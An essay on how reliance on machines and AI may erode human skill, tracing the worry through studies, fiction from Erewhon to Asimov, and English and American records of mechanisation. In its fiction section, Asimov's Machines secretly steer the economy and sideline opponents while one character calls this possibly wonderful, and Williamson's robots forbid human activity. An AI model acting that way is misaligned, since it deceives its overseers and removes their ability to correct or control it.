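# Dependence on machines and the loss of human skill: from early science fiction to AI

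## What the concern claims

People who hand more and more of their work to machines may lose the skill to do it, then the ability to check or repair the machines, and finally control over the systems they depend on. Novelists have made this argument since the 1870s. Economists, engineers and psychologists have since tested parts of it, and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) into medicine, programming and office work has revived it.

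In Poland, experienced colonoscopy specialists began to work with an AI system that flags precancerous growths on the screen in real time. The system was available only on some days. On the days without it, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the doctors found at least one such growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% in the three months before the system arrived. The worry is that they seemed to have become worse at doing the work alone, even though they still had the job and did the work, but whether they really lost skill is disputed.

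### From delegation to loss of control

The full argument is a chain of six steps:

1. People delegate a piece of work to a machine.
2. They stop practising it.
3. The experienced get worse at it, and beginners never learn it.
4. The machine's errors go unnoticed, and nobody can repair it or stand in for it.
5. Going back to the old way of working becomes too costly.
6. Control over the work, and over whatever hangs on it, passes from people.

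People can delegate part of a job to a machine and still do the rest themselves. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for letting a tool do some of a person's remembering, calculating or reasoning. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, give the calculator, satellite navigation and the internet as everyday examples. A person who offloads one part of a task stops practising that part. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, describe a hypothetical surgeon whose AI assistant helps her choose a technique and find her way through the anatomy. She continues to operate successfully and has no occasion to find out how she would manage without the assistant.

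Practice matters because people learn much of their skill as a by-product of doing the work. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on medical expertise, summarises the usual account, in which clinicians who delegate a task lose the repetition and correction that kept their eye and judgement sharp.

Skill decay means that a person gets worse at a skill they no longer practise. For example, a radiologist who has read scans for years with software that highlights suspicious regions might miss a faint abnormality when the software is down. Macnamara and colleagues expect AI to speed up decay. They reason that AI takes over the thinking, and that disuse does more damage to skills that demand thought than to mainly physical ones. They inferred this from older research on disuse and automation, and when they wrote, they knew of no study of how AI assistants affect their users' skills.

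Never-skilling means that a beginner fails to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) uses chest pain as an example. Of about 42.6 million visits to American emergency departments for chest pain, only 5.1% ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome (a sudden shortage of blood to the heart, including heart attacks), and more than half had causes outside the heart. So the doctor's first job is to list possible explanations. A trainee who lets AI draft that list every time gets no practice in making one, only in comparing it with the patient.

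The chain then moves from skill to oversight, which means checking what a machine does and being able to correct or stop it. Oversight can be ruined by lost skill or by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even against other evidence. The two are different problems. Even a fully competent person can have automation bias, and the bias ends when the machine is removed, as Macnamara and colleagues point out, whereas removing the machine does not restore a decayed skill.

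If a machine stops altogether, the outcome depends on fallback capacity, meaning the people, knowledge and equipment that could take over. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), an economic model of workers who stand in for a fallible AI, workers are needed less often when the AI is more reliable, so they get less practice. By that logic, fallback capacity would be weakest for the most reliable machines.

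Dependence here means that a user could not bear the consequences of giving up a machine. Heavy use alone is not dependence. An office that keeps its accounts on software all day is not dependent if it could return to ledgers next week with some complaints and overtime, but it may be if its last bookkeeper has retired. The final step, in which people lose control, is familiar from fiction such as E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), whose characters live inside a machine that none of them understands as a whole.

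### Three meanings of "deskilling"

Economists often have something else in mind when they talk about lost skill. Job deskilling means that a job comes to need less skill than before, whatever happens to the abilities of the people in it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, uses the word this way in its Economic Index report of January 2026. Take away the tasks that people already give to Claude, the report argues, and travel agents would lose the complex planning and keep the routine purchase of tickets. An agent who planned journeys last year can still plan one; the job has merely stopped asking for it. (Give her a few years of selling tickets, of course, and job deskilling may bring on skill decay.)

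Automation can also make a job more skilled. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Expertise* that this depends on whether the tasks that remain demand more or less expertise. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they contrast accounting clerks with inventory clerks, on whom the computerisation of routine tasks had opposite effects.

Writers use "deskilling" for all of this, sometimes changing the meaning within a few lines. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, define it first as a reduction of the skill that a task requires, and in the next sentence as the gradual erosion of clinical reasoning. A researcher quoted in the journal JMIR applies "de-skilling" to learners who let AI do the hard part for them, which is never-skilling. Medical authors have tried to separate these meanings. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* traces three terms to Berzin and Topol: deskilling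 for the erosion of a skill someone already has, never-skilling for the failure to acquire one, and mis-skilling for learning a machine's error as knowledge. Natali and colleagues (2025), in a review of the medical literature, use "upskilling inhibition" for cases where AI reduces the chances to learn.

Confusing these claims becomes a problem when someone cites evidence for one to support another. Wage data on travel agents cannot show that anyone forgot how to plan a trip. Novices failing a quiz after an hour with an AI assistant is not evidence about whether experienced workers lose skill.

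### Four claims and what would test them

The chain contains four claims, and each needs evidence of its own:

- Practised skill decays.
- Beginners do not acquire new skill.
- People can no longer check or replace the machine.
- Society loses control.

Decay and failure to learn both show up in unaided performance, which is how well a person does a task without the machine. To test for decay, a researcher would measure the same people's unaided performance on comparable tasks before and after a long period of using the machine, alongside a group that kept practising without it. A fall among the machine's users alone would confirm the claim, and steady scores over years would count heavily against it. The tasks have to be comparable because other differences can also change the scores. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that critics of the Polish study objected that the patients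 before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The fall should also last beyond a few days of ordinary work without the machine, because otherwise a lapse of attention would explain it just as well as lost skill. Natali and colleagues found no systematic evidence on how, when and for whom AI causes decay in healthcare. Decay is difficult to study partly because it is gradual and people often do not notice it.

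Popular versions of the claim tend to overreach. Cash and colleagues distinguish skills that people learn, such as doing arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, from basic abilities such as working memory and selective attention. Research on cognitive training has generally found that practice improves the practised task and little else, so basic abilities seem hard to improve and may also be hard to weaken. However, *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of research on AI at work, suggests that people who reason less on the job may lose broader capabilities as well. I think most psychologists would agree that Cash and colleagues have the better argument, though Cash and colleagues leave open what offloading mental work might do over decades or in early childhood.

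Macnamara and colleagues sketch the right experiment for testing never-skilling. Learners would be randomly assigned to practise with or without a capable AI assistant, and then everyone would work without it. If the assisted group did better during practice but worse afterwards, its practice scores reflected the machine's skill and hid what the learners had missed. If it did as well or better afterwards, the claim would fail for that task and that way of using the tool. A short trial can show that learners missed a lesson, but effects over a career take years to observe. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* reports that the researchers who set out the idea in *Nature Medicine* concede that there is no direct evidence from medical training.

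Lost skill does not by itself prove that people can no longer check or replace the machine. An editor can spot a bad chapter without being able to write a good one. Researchers could test the claim by planting known errors in the machine's output and counting how many the overseers catch, or by switching the machine off and seeing whether the work continues at a tolerable standard. It would be refuted if overseers caught errors as well as people who still practise the skill, and the work continued at that standard without the machine. Self-reported confidence is a poor substitute for these tests. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave study, infers partly from reported confidence that people's competence at checking eroded. But Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, cite work in which people who relied more on AI caught fewer of its errors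 and felt no less confident.

The claim that society loses control is about institutions, so laboratory experiments cannot test it. Supporting it would require historical cases in which a government or company wanted to change or stop a system but could not, because nobody who remained knew another way to run things. Lost skill has to be the cause, because organisations can depend on a system for other reasons. A city depends on its electric pumps however many engineers it employs, and a contract may prevent a firm from leaving its software. Organisations that gave up a system after long use and rebuilt the skill in time would be evidence against the claim.

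Any of these claims can be true while a later one is false. Even if each claim is fairly likely, all of them together are less likely to be true than any single one.

### When the loss of a skill is a harm

People have always given up skills that tools made unnecessary. Few can make fire by friction now that we have matches, and hardly anyone minds. Complaints about such losses are also very old. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, which The Baffler compares to the debate about ChatGPT, King Thamus objects that writing will make learners forgetful because they will stop using their memories. He may have been right, but almost nobody would give up writing to get that memory back. Practicing an unnecessary skill also takes time that could go into a useful one. Even Macnamara and colleagues, who worry about skill decay, accept that human skill at a task may become unnecessary if AI gets near perfect at it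 in nearly all circumstances.

Not every lost skill is a harm, but a narrower worry remains. The Substack writer carlolc, in *No, AI won't deskill students*, takes the worry to be about capacities that people still need, and allows that they may still need a skill after handing the task to a machine. Losing a skill is therefore a harm only if the machine can fail, people need the skill to check the machine, or they value the skill for itself.

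A match that fails can be replaced with the next one in the box. Failure does serious harm when it is widespread or sudden, the work cannot wait and the fallback capacity has gone. An AI system in a hospital may be offline, biased or wrong, or it may have no data on a new virus. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a philosophical paper, uses the extreme case of an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics over a wide area. Coping with such failures requires only that enough people keep the skill, in good enough practice and close enough to where the machine fails.

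A machine can also mislead people while working exactly as intended. NEPC, an education policy centre in Colorado, retells a case from the Canadian Arctic, where a party was searching for an overdue traveller in a blizzard. An elder realised that the satellite navigation was taking them straight towards pressure ridges and dangerous ice, so he took over and found the way using the wind and snowdrifts. The device had given the correct direction to the destination, so nobody could have foreseen the danger from its reliability figures. Only someone who could have made the journey without the device could have seen the mistake. People don't need the skill themselves to catch a mistake when they have an independent check, such as a second calculator to test the first.

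Some skills would be worth having even if the machine never failed and never needed checking. carlolc mentions independence, the pleasure of being good at something and the tie to a craft or tradition, but says the deskilling worry is not about these. *The fundamental skills approach* puts independence at the centre. It objects to asking a language model whom to date or having it write one's first academic essay, but not to using a robot vacuum cleaner or a pocket calculator. The difference, on this view, is that some skills make up a person's or a community's autonomy: the capacity for informed decisions over a lifetime, for democratic decision-making, and for things like moral judgement that AI supposedly cannot simulate. The claim about simulation is a guess about the limits of machines, and the argument from autonomy is stronger without it, because a person who lets a machine make all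 her choices has given something up even if the machine chooses well.

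## Machine dependence in fiction, from Erewhon to Asimov

Novelists described most of the steps from delegation to loss of control long before anyone measured any of them. A reader can treat each story as an argument about what people hand over to machines, how this weakens them, and whether they would come to harm even if the machines never failed. The writers disagree most about the last point. In some stories the machine breaks down and leaves its users helpless, while in others the harm comes from a machine that works perfectly.

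In nineteenth-century England, people argued in pamphlets, poems and satires about what would become of the workers whom machines replaced. Monti's *Automated Futures in Early English Science Fiction* treats this debate, the "Machinery Question", as the background to the first fiction about automation. Karl Marx was writing his notes on machinery in the same period. Mockery of mechanical thinking is older. Monti cites *Gulliver's Travels*, in which a professor shows off a machine that can produce texts of any kind.

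### A servant that becomes the master

In *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler imagined a country that had destroyed most of its machines, and he devoted three chapters to the treatise that persuaded its people to do so. He had first tried out the idea in "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 article in a New Zealand newspaper.

The treatise's unnamed author starts from evolution. The earth was once a hot, lifeless ball, yet consciousness appeared on it, so nobody can rule out that machines will acquire it too. He fears how fast machines improve compared with plants and animals, rather than any machine that already exists.

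He then answers the objection that machines exist only to be useful and that people scrap any machine that stops being so. He replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master", and offers a thought experiment. If every machine were taken away at once, he says, humanity would die out in six weeks, apart from a few wretches who would soon be worse than monkeys. But he rigs the experiment by also taking away every knife and rag of clothing, all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanical laws. These people die partly because he has made them ignorant, and he has not shown that using machines made anyone forget anything.

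Later he makes a better case. Steam power allowed the population to grow, so if it suddenly disappeared, society could not return to its earlier state because there would be far too many people to feed. Society would depend on steam power even if every craftsman had kept his skill. Competition strengthens this dependence. Anyone who neglects the best machines falls behind those who use them, so nobody can comfortably give them up alone.

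The treatise also has a shrewd passage about who controls a train. The driver can stop the engine whenever he pleases, but he chooses to stop only where others have told him to, or when something blocks the line, because he needs the food and warmth that his masters provide. He therefore has very little control, even though he has all his skill and a working brake.

The machines in this account do not break down. Some of the author's compatriots even look forward to living as the machines' domestic animals, well fed and kindly treated. They say that most people will accept any arrangement that brings them better food and clothing more cheaply, and that the change will be too gradual to offend anyone. He replies that he has nothing in common with people who argue like this and that the idea of his descendants being surpassed horrifies him, which gives readers who do not share his horror little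 reason to object.

Only one opponent answers the treatise seriously. He sees a machine as an extra limb. A spade lengthens a man's forearm, and when a man carries a notebook, "His memory goes in his pocket-book." This is an approving description of cognitive offloading. But he also fears that machines, by making life easier for the weak, would let them pass on their weakness until the human body shrank to a useless remnant. This is the closest Butler comes to describing lost ability, and the loss happens through heredity over many generations, not through individuals' lack of practice.

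The treatise persuades the Erewhonians to give up their machines. After years of arguing over whether to spare a washerwoman's mangle, they destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, which leads to civil wars that nearly ruin the country.

This should not be read as a forecast. In the preface to the second edition, Butler denied that he was mocking Darwin and called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", suited to a book he refused to name. Norbert Wiener, one of the founders of cybernetics, still took the warning at face value. According to Monti, Wiener wrote in 1960 that the catastrophe Butler foresaw was coming nearer as machines became more efficient. Butler's comparison of steam engines with animals is probably specious, as he said, but the points about population and competition do not depend on it.

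### A machine that nobody can mend

The plot of *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) centres on a breakdown. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Automation*, Forster wrote the story in response to H. G. Wells's optimistic forecasts.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground, each alone in a small hexagonal room with buttons to call for food, music, a bath or a bed, and to see their friends. Vashti, who lectures on the history of music, seldom needs to leave her armchair. She owns one book, the Book of the Machine, where she can look up which button to press for any problem. Her son Kuno, however, wants to see the surface of the earth.

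The bodies of these people have weakened through disuse and selection. When a passenger drops his Book on the way into an airship, where the floor does not rise to return it, he feels the muscles of his arm to see how they have failed him and leaves the Book lying there. The regime also examines infants at birth and kills those who promise to be strong. Kuno has some strength anyway, and he finds that he can reverse the effects of disuse. He trains without a teacher, pacing the railway platform outside his room until he recovers a sense of near and far, and exercising until he can hang by his hands. He then climbs an old ventilation shaft into the open air.

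A series of decisions that each seem sensible enough dooms the others. Hardly anyone visits the surface, so the authorities abolish the respirators that people believe they need to survive the outer air. A few lecturers complain that they can no longer reach their subject, but they soon find that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating when they compile it from earlier lectures. A celebrated speaker even warns his audience against first-hand ideas. The respirators were a backup, and people gave them up because they had not needed them lately. In doing so, they also gave up the means of checking the common belief about the surface, which was wrong, since Kuno had met a woman living there.

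People also lose their understanding of the Machine. Its designers are dead, and although they left full directions, their successors have each mastered only a portion of them. The better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's, and nobody understands the whole Machine.

Then the faults begin. Vashti hears gasping sighs in her music and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair. When she threatens to complain to the Central Committee instead, she learns that the first committee would have to forward her complaint. Over time she comes to hear the sighs as part of the melody. Others get used to mouldy artificial fruit, stinking bath water and the poetry machine's bad rhymes.

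People protest only when the beds fail to appear, because they cannot get used to going without sleep. The Committee then admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, and the public sympathises and agrees to wait. As the light and air get worse, people talk of emergency measures, and the inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to familiarise themselves with the central power station in France. Then the communication system fails worldwide without warning, and the people underground die.

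Vashti hears the fault and reports it through the proper channel, so she does not suffer from automation bias, at least at first. Her oversight fails because reporting changes nothing, and she then lowers her standard to match what the Machine delivers. The repair system is the Machine's most important part. The general ignorance does little harm while that system works, but once it fails, faults pile up everywhere and nobody can make repairs by hand.

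Kuno thinks the harm began long before the Machine broke down. He tells his mother, Vashti, that people made the Machine to do their will but can no longer make it do so, and that it has robbed them of the sense of space and of touch. He would have had this complaint even if the Machine had run for ever, though Vashti, who is content, would not. Forster therefore describes one harm that comes from the Machine's breakdown and another that occurs even while it works.

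### The pencil that nobody can make

Forster treats it as ominous that nobody understands the whole Machine. Half a century later, in *I, Pencil*, Leonard Read (1958) observed that nobody knows everything involved in making an ordinary pencil, but he found this reassuring.

Read, an American advocate of free markets, has the pencil recount its own family tree. Its cedar comes from California and Oregon, its graphite from Ceylon, its clay from Mississippi and the pumice in its eraser from Italy. Making it also takes the people who made the loggers' saws and grew the loggers' coffee, and the lighthouse keepers who guided the ships. No single person knows how to make a pencil, not even the president of the pencil company, yet American factories were making about one and a half billion a year. Millions of people each contribute a little know-how in exchange for things they want, and nobody directs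 the whole process.

If this is right, ignorance of the whole is normal for anyone who lives in an economy, and it cannot by itself bring an economy down. The Machine's attendants, like the people who make pencils, have each mastered their own portion of the work. The collapse is better explained by the lack of alternatives to the Machine than by the absence of a master mind. A pencil factory that lets its quality slip will lose customers to a rival, but Vashti has nowhere else to get her music. The factory can look for another graphite mine if one closes, but there is no second Mending Apparatus. And once the respirators have gone, hardly anyone can leave.

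This reassurance holds only if somebody still understands each part of the work, even though nobody needs to understand the whole. In Read's account, all the know-how belongs to living people who use it at work, and he insists that the trade cannot do without the miner or the logger. Suppose that machines took over the mining, the logging and the lacquering, and that the people who used to do this work forgot how. Prices would go on coordinating production as long as the machines ran, but when one failed, there might be nobody who could repair it or do its work. *I, Pencil* does not consider this case, or any other sudden failure.

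Read argues in the essay that once a government has had a monopoly on delivering the mail, most people come to believe that nobody else could deliver it efficiently. He meant this as a criticism of governments, but it also gives some support to the other side, because it describes how a society can stop looking for alternatives while it still has the skill to build one.

### When the machines keep working

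In *The Machine Stops*, better maintenance would at least have prevented the deaths. Several later writers imagined machines that already work well, so better maintenance would not help.

In *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Capek (1923) first staged in Prague in 1921, people hand over labour itself to robots, artificial people mass-produced on an island by a secret process. Harry Domin, the general manager, promises that within ten years the robots will make so much corn and cloth that goods will be practically free, poverty will vanish and people will live only to perfect themselves. Alquist, the company's builder, answers that there was some kind of virtue in toil.

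His objection cannot prevail because robots are so much cheaper than workmen. A robot replaces two and a half workmen, costs $150 and runs for three-quarters of a cent an hour, so a factory that does not buy robots will go out of business. *Erewhon* makes the same argument from competition, but without figures.

Ten years later, workers in America have risen against the robots, and people have armed the robots to suppress the revolt. Governments have turned robots into soldiers. Women have stopped having children, and Dr Gall, a scientist at the factory, explains that people are becoming superfluous. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse and governments want larger armies. Nobody dares to propose stopping production altogether, because having robots do the work is so convenient. A robot called Radius tells Domin's wife, Helena, that people do nothing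 but talk and give orders. The robots then revolt and kill everyone except Alquist.

A few hundred robots lead the revolt in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* Gall had secretly altered them to be more like people, as Helena wished. Human weakness does not cause the revolt, but dependence on robots explains why it succeeds. The robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one and already do the fighting, and they quickly seize the firearms, telegraphs, railways and ships. People might have survived if they still had their own soldiers and railway workers.

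The robots soon face the same problem, because they cannot make more of themselves. Helena has burnt the manuscript that explains how to make them, and they have killed the scientists who might have reconstructed it. They spared Alquist because he works with his hands, but he is a builder and cannot recover the formula, so nobody will replace the robots when their bodies wear out. Critics in London wrote a great deal about the robots. According to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the playwright replied that he had been much more interested in men.

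Doubts about machines appeared early in the American pulp magazines, which sold cheap fiction to a mass readership. SF Encyclopedia finds them in David H. Keller's "The Threat of the Robot" (1929) and Miles J. Breuer's "Paradise and Iron" (1930). In "The City of the Living Dead" (1930), by Laurence Manning and Fletcher Pratt, people live encased in silver wires that meet all their needs and supply all their experiences. In John W. Campbell's "Twilight" (1934), the machines outlive their builders on a dying earth, whereas in his "The Machine" (1935), humanity breaks free of a benevolent machine that had provided everything.

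In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots exist to serve people and guard them from harm. Because nearly everything a person might do carries some risk, the robots forbid nearly everything. They are working as designed, so better maintenance or a second repair system, either of which might have saved Vashti, would only make these people more helpless. People have grown feeble because the robots prevent them from practising, not because they are lazy. The robots would also stop anyone who tried to train in secret, as Kuno did.

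Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952) is about a hopeless revolution against the automation of human life. SF Encyclopedia connects the fear of automation with the view that people justify their existence by working. On that view, a man who has kept all his skills still loses something when nobody needs him, so the grievance behind such stories has little to do with whether people could still do the old work. The loss of being needed could occur even if all four claims were false.

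Fritz Leiber's comic novel *The Silver Eggheads* (1962) comes closer to the modern worry about losing skills. Its novelists have become figureheads who operate prose-generating "wordmills". They rise up and destroy the mills, and only then find that writing without them is harder than they had supposed.

### Asimov on control and on arithmetic

Isaac Asimov treated the loss of control and the loss of skill in separate stories, which makes them useful to compare.

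In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), people have handed control of the world economy to a few great computers, the Machines. Small problems have begun to appear, such as a surplus of steel and a delay in building a canal. The head of the world government suspects a fault, but nobody can check the calculations, because engineers used earlier machines to help design the Machines, over several generations, and no longer understand how they work. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, concludes that there is no fault and that the Machines are causing the small losses on purpose. They are reducing the influence of people who oppose them, because they have worked out that humanity would suffer without the Machines.

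People no longer oversee or control the machines, and the world is peaceful and prosperous. The official is horrified, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful. The contented Erewhonians would have agreed with her, and Asimov gives their opponents no new argument. He does add a reason why people might not notice the change. From outside, a machine that pursues its own policy looks much like one that makes occasional mistakes.

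In "The Feeling of Power" (1958), computers have done all arithmetic for so long that people no longer know a human being can do it. A lowly technician named Aub reconstructs it by studying how the computers work, and shows a group of sceptical officials that he can multiply on paper. The loss is an example of never-skilling over many generations, since nobody alive had learned arithmetic and then forgotten it.

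The loss also turns out to be reversible, for reasons particular to arithmetic. A patient man can still work out the method from the machines, and anyone with a pocket computer can check his answers. A lost surgical technique would be much harder to recover by taking apart the robot that performs it. The recovery doesn't make anyone safer, either. The military sees a chance to replace the expensive computers in its missiles with men, and Aub, appalled, kills himself.

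### The optimists, and what stories can prove

Some writers were more hopeful about machines. Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888) is SF Encyclopedia's leading example of the hope that machine production would free people from the burden of labour. Hugo Gernsback's *Ralph 124C 41+*, which began to appear in 1911, emphasized machines that provide the necessities of life.

Capek gave this hope one of the best speeches in his play, though it looks naive beside a list of catastrophes. The robots have already surrounded the house when Domin says that he regrets nothing. He says that work and life were too hard, and that he wanted no soul to be broken by other people's machinery. Alquist retorts that the shareholders dreamed only of dividends. That may be true, but the old labour was still hard. An optimist like Domin can admit that people will forget how to weave and dig, and ask why they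 should mind. To answer him, a pessimist has to show why losing these skills is worse than forgetting how to make fire by friction.

By the late 1940s some of the optimists had grown more cautious. Several writers whom Campbell published as a magazine editor, including Williamson, held that robots and computers would be a tremendous asset if people learned to use them responsibly. The ending of Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, serialized in 1948, reversed the moral of "With Folded Hands".

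Stories are good at laying out a mechanism step by step, so a reader can check whether each step follows. Sometimes one doesn't, as with the six weeks in *Erewhon*, but most of the steps in *The Machine Stops* do. People scrap equipment they seldom use and get tired of complaining, and these habits can add up to something dangerous without anyone being stupid. Stories can also separate harms that people tend to lump together, such as the helplessness of Vashti's neighbours when the air fails and that of Williamson's characters, whose robots never fail.

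These stories are not evidence of how likely any of this is. An author chooses the premises, and the outcomes here depend heavily on them, such as a single repair system in one story and a single manuscript in another. The stories also differ enormously in how fast the change comes. The complacent voices in *Erewhon* do not expect the machines to rule for another ten thousand years, or even a hundred thousand, while Gall is appalled that mankind should be dying out after thirty years of competition with robots. The choice of plots is also biased. A society that kept a few people in practice and got through its breakdowns with some inconvenience would make a dull story, so fiction contains few such societies, however common they may be in life. Williamson drew opposite morals from much the same robots within a year, and neither ending is evidence against the other.

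## Economic history: what mechanisation did to skill

Economists began arguing about what specialised factory work did to workers about a century before Butler published *Erewhon*. Historians can now check part of that argument, because clergymen, census-takers and government inspectors recorded who did which job, sometimes both before and after the machines arrived. These records are mainly evidence about job deskilling, and only indirectly about skill decay.

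### From Smith to Braverman

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith admired how the division of labour raised output but worried about its effect on workers. His pin factory split the making of a pin into about eighteen operations, and a man who repeated one of them all day became very quick at it. Later in the book, Smith wrote that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations has no occasion to use his understanding and becomes "as stupid and ignorant as it is possible for a human creature to become". Smith thought the worker would lose general judgement as well as craft skill, which is the kind of claim that Cash and colleagues doubt. He blamed repetition rather than machinery, and wanted the public to help pay for elementary schools as a remedy.

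Andrew Ure, a chemist and early champion of the factory, gave machines the central role in deskilling and welcomed the result. In an 1835 passage quoted in the working paper *De-skilling* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2023), he explains that skilled labour was usually the most expensive part of production, and that the factory would replace it step by step until only "mere overlookers of machines" remained. Ure therefore saw deskilling as a large part of the reason to buy machines. An often-repeated example is the Portsmouth naval dockyard. According to an engineering historian of the 1920s, ten unskilled men using the new machinery there did the work of 110 skilled men.

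Karl Marx read Ure closely and drew the opposite moral. In *Capital* (1867) he argued that the skill of handling a tool passes to the machine along with the tool, so that the worker ends up serving the machine. He was most concerned with power. An owner who can replace a craftsman with almost anybody has much less to fear from a strike. In this argument, workers lose control to the owners, who know how to stop the machines.

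Harry Braverman, an American who had trained as a coppersmith, revived the thesis in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that modern managers separate the planning of work from its execution, keeping the knowledge themselves and giving workers instructions, in offices as much as on the shop floor. Critics replied that he idealised the old craftsman and paid too little attention to new skilled occupations and to workers who resisted.

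None of these writers had figures that could settle whether jobs in general came to need less skill, or how much of any decline machines caused.

### English occupations, 1550 to 1850

The longest series comes from English parish registers, in which clergymen sometimes noted a man's occupation when he married, had a child baptised or was buried. In *Human Capital Formation from Occupations* (2015), de Pleijt and Weisdorf coded the occupations of more than 30,000 men in 26 parishes. They counted each man once, by his first recorded occupation, because richer men had more children and would otherwise appear too often.

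They used a scheme called HISCLASS to turn job titles into skill levels. A coder matches each title to one of 1,675 standard historical occupations. The scheme's designers gave each occupation a skill level based on two scores that American employment officials had developed to match job-seekers with vacancies. One score reflects the reasoning, language and mathematics a job demands, and the other how long it takes to learn. The four levels are unskilled (a labourer, for example), lower-skilled (a weaver), medium-skilled (a smith) and highly skilled (a lawyer).

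About 20% of men were unskilled until 1700, compared with 39% by the first half of the nineteenth century. Nearly all of the change was among manual workers. Sources that cover far more of the country suggest a smaller rise, from 29% in 1688 to 42% in 1841.

Changes in record-keeping could easily produce a trend like this. In the late sixteenth century clergymen recorded an occupation for only 13% of the men, and in the early nineteenth for 69%. If they first noted only the more respectable trades and later noted everybody's, the workforce would seem to lose skill even if it hadn't. De Pleijt and Weisdorf therefore repeated the analysis for eight parishes, using only the years in which at least 95% of men had a recorded occupation. A man was still about 22 percentage points more likely to be unskilled in 1800–1850 than in 1550–1599. But in this sample most of the rise came before 1700, when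 practical steam power had barely begun. De Pleijt and Weisdorf warn that this timing may also be an artefact, because different parishes kept good registers in different years.

Job titles are an imprecise measure of skill. "Labourer" covered men of very different abilities, and much of the measured rise comes from the growing number of men with that title. Even with every labourer moved up a level, the share of men in the two lowest levels still rose from 50% to 63% after 1700. The work behind a title can also change. A seventeenth-century tailor made whole garments to order, while a nineteenth-century tailor might have sewn one part of a garment in a sweatshop. HISCLASS gives both men the same level, so the series may well understate job deskilling in the crafts.

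The increase in unskilled work came mainly in agricultural parishes, which is surprising if machines caused it. In these parishes the probability of being unskilled rose by about 30 percentage points over the three centuries. In industrial parishes it rose by about 5 points, too little to distinguish from no change. In Shepshed, the only one of the eight parishes where more than half of the men worked in manufacturing, it fell. Lancashire, the heart of the cotton industry, had about the same share of unskilled men in 1812 as in 1725.

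Changes in Gainsborough, a market town in Lincolnshire, suggest what was happening in the countryside. Between 1600 and 1750 its husbandmen and cottagers, who worked small plots, virtually disappeared, while the shares of larger farmers and hired labourers rose. Men who might once have run a smallholding now worked for wages because the land had passed into fewer hands, not because machines had replaced their skill.

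The evidence from Banbury, in Oxfordshire, looks closer to Marx's account. From the early eighteenth century to the early nineteenth, weavers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% of the sampled workforce and smiths from 4.8% to 2.8%. But the trades that could build and fit machinery grew a little. Carpenters, joiners, turners and wrights went from 11% to 14% of the town's manufacturing workers, and new job titles such as engine operator and watchmaker reached nearly 3%. De Pleijt and Weisdorf find that this supports both the historians who stress lost crafts and those who think industry needed a small number of excellent workmen.

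### The same shoe by hand and by machine

American evidence comes much closer to isolating the effect of machines. In 1894 Congress ordered the Commissioner of Labor to investigate how machinery affected the productivity of labour. His agents visited some of the most modern factories and listed every operation needed to make a precisely defined product, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade calf shoes with laces. For each operation they recorded the worker's job title and the time it took. They then collected the same information for the old hand method, and the office matched the two lists. The government published the results in 1899 as the Hand and Machine Labor study, which ran to almost 1,600 pages.

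In the published version of *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode used this study to compare 4,398 matched operations, or small groups of operations, across 550 products. They sorted 1,703 job titles into white-collar workers, skilled manual workers, semi-skilled operatives and common labourers. They counted an operation as deskilled if operatives and labourers did a larger share of it under the machine method.

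By that test, 36% of the operations lost skill. On average, skilled manual workers accounted for 43% of the working time on an operation under the hand method and 12% under the machine method. When an operation lost skill, an operative usually took over all of it from a craftsman.

The steam engine cannot account for all of the decline in skilled work, because only 55% of the operations in these modern factories used powered machinery at any point. Skilled workers' share of the time fell by 36 percentage points in the powered operations, but it also fell by 24 points in operations where people still worked without power.

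Factory owners chose which operations to power, presumably those where it paid best, so the difference between the two numbers would not measure the engine's effect. Atack and colleagues needed a predictor of power use that did not depend on an owner's choice, and they found one in the wording of the study. The description of each operation usually begins with a word such as "cutting" or "sewing". Working only from a list of these words, a team member who knew the history of technology sorted them by whether any machine in the late nineteenth century could have done that kind of work. "Cutting", "sewing" and "stitching" went into one group, and "making", "overseeing" and "marking" into the other. The team then used this sorting to predict which operations had power, and used the prediction to compare operations within the same product.

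On this estimate, powered machinery made an operation about 10 percentage points more likely to lose skill. Since 55% of operations had power, machinery accounts for about 5.6 of the 35.7 points of deskilling, or 16%. A plain comparison without the sorted words puts the share at about 7%. The 2023 working paper gave a range of 7 to 15%, close to the published results. The 16% estimate is not very precise, and its standard error implies a range of about 4% to 27%.

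The estimate may also be biased, though it is hard to say in which direction. The method assumes that the kind of work affects skill only through the use of power. That seems doubtful for overseeing, since a foreman's job is likely to stay skilled with or without an engine, and if so, even 16% is too high. On the other hand, comparing operations within one product misses any effect of machinery on the factory as a whole. If an owner bought a stitching machine and reorganised all the handwork around it, the handwork would lose skill because of the machine, but the comparison would not count that loss.

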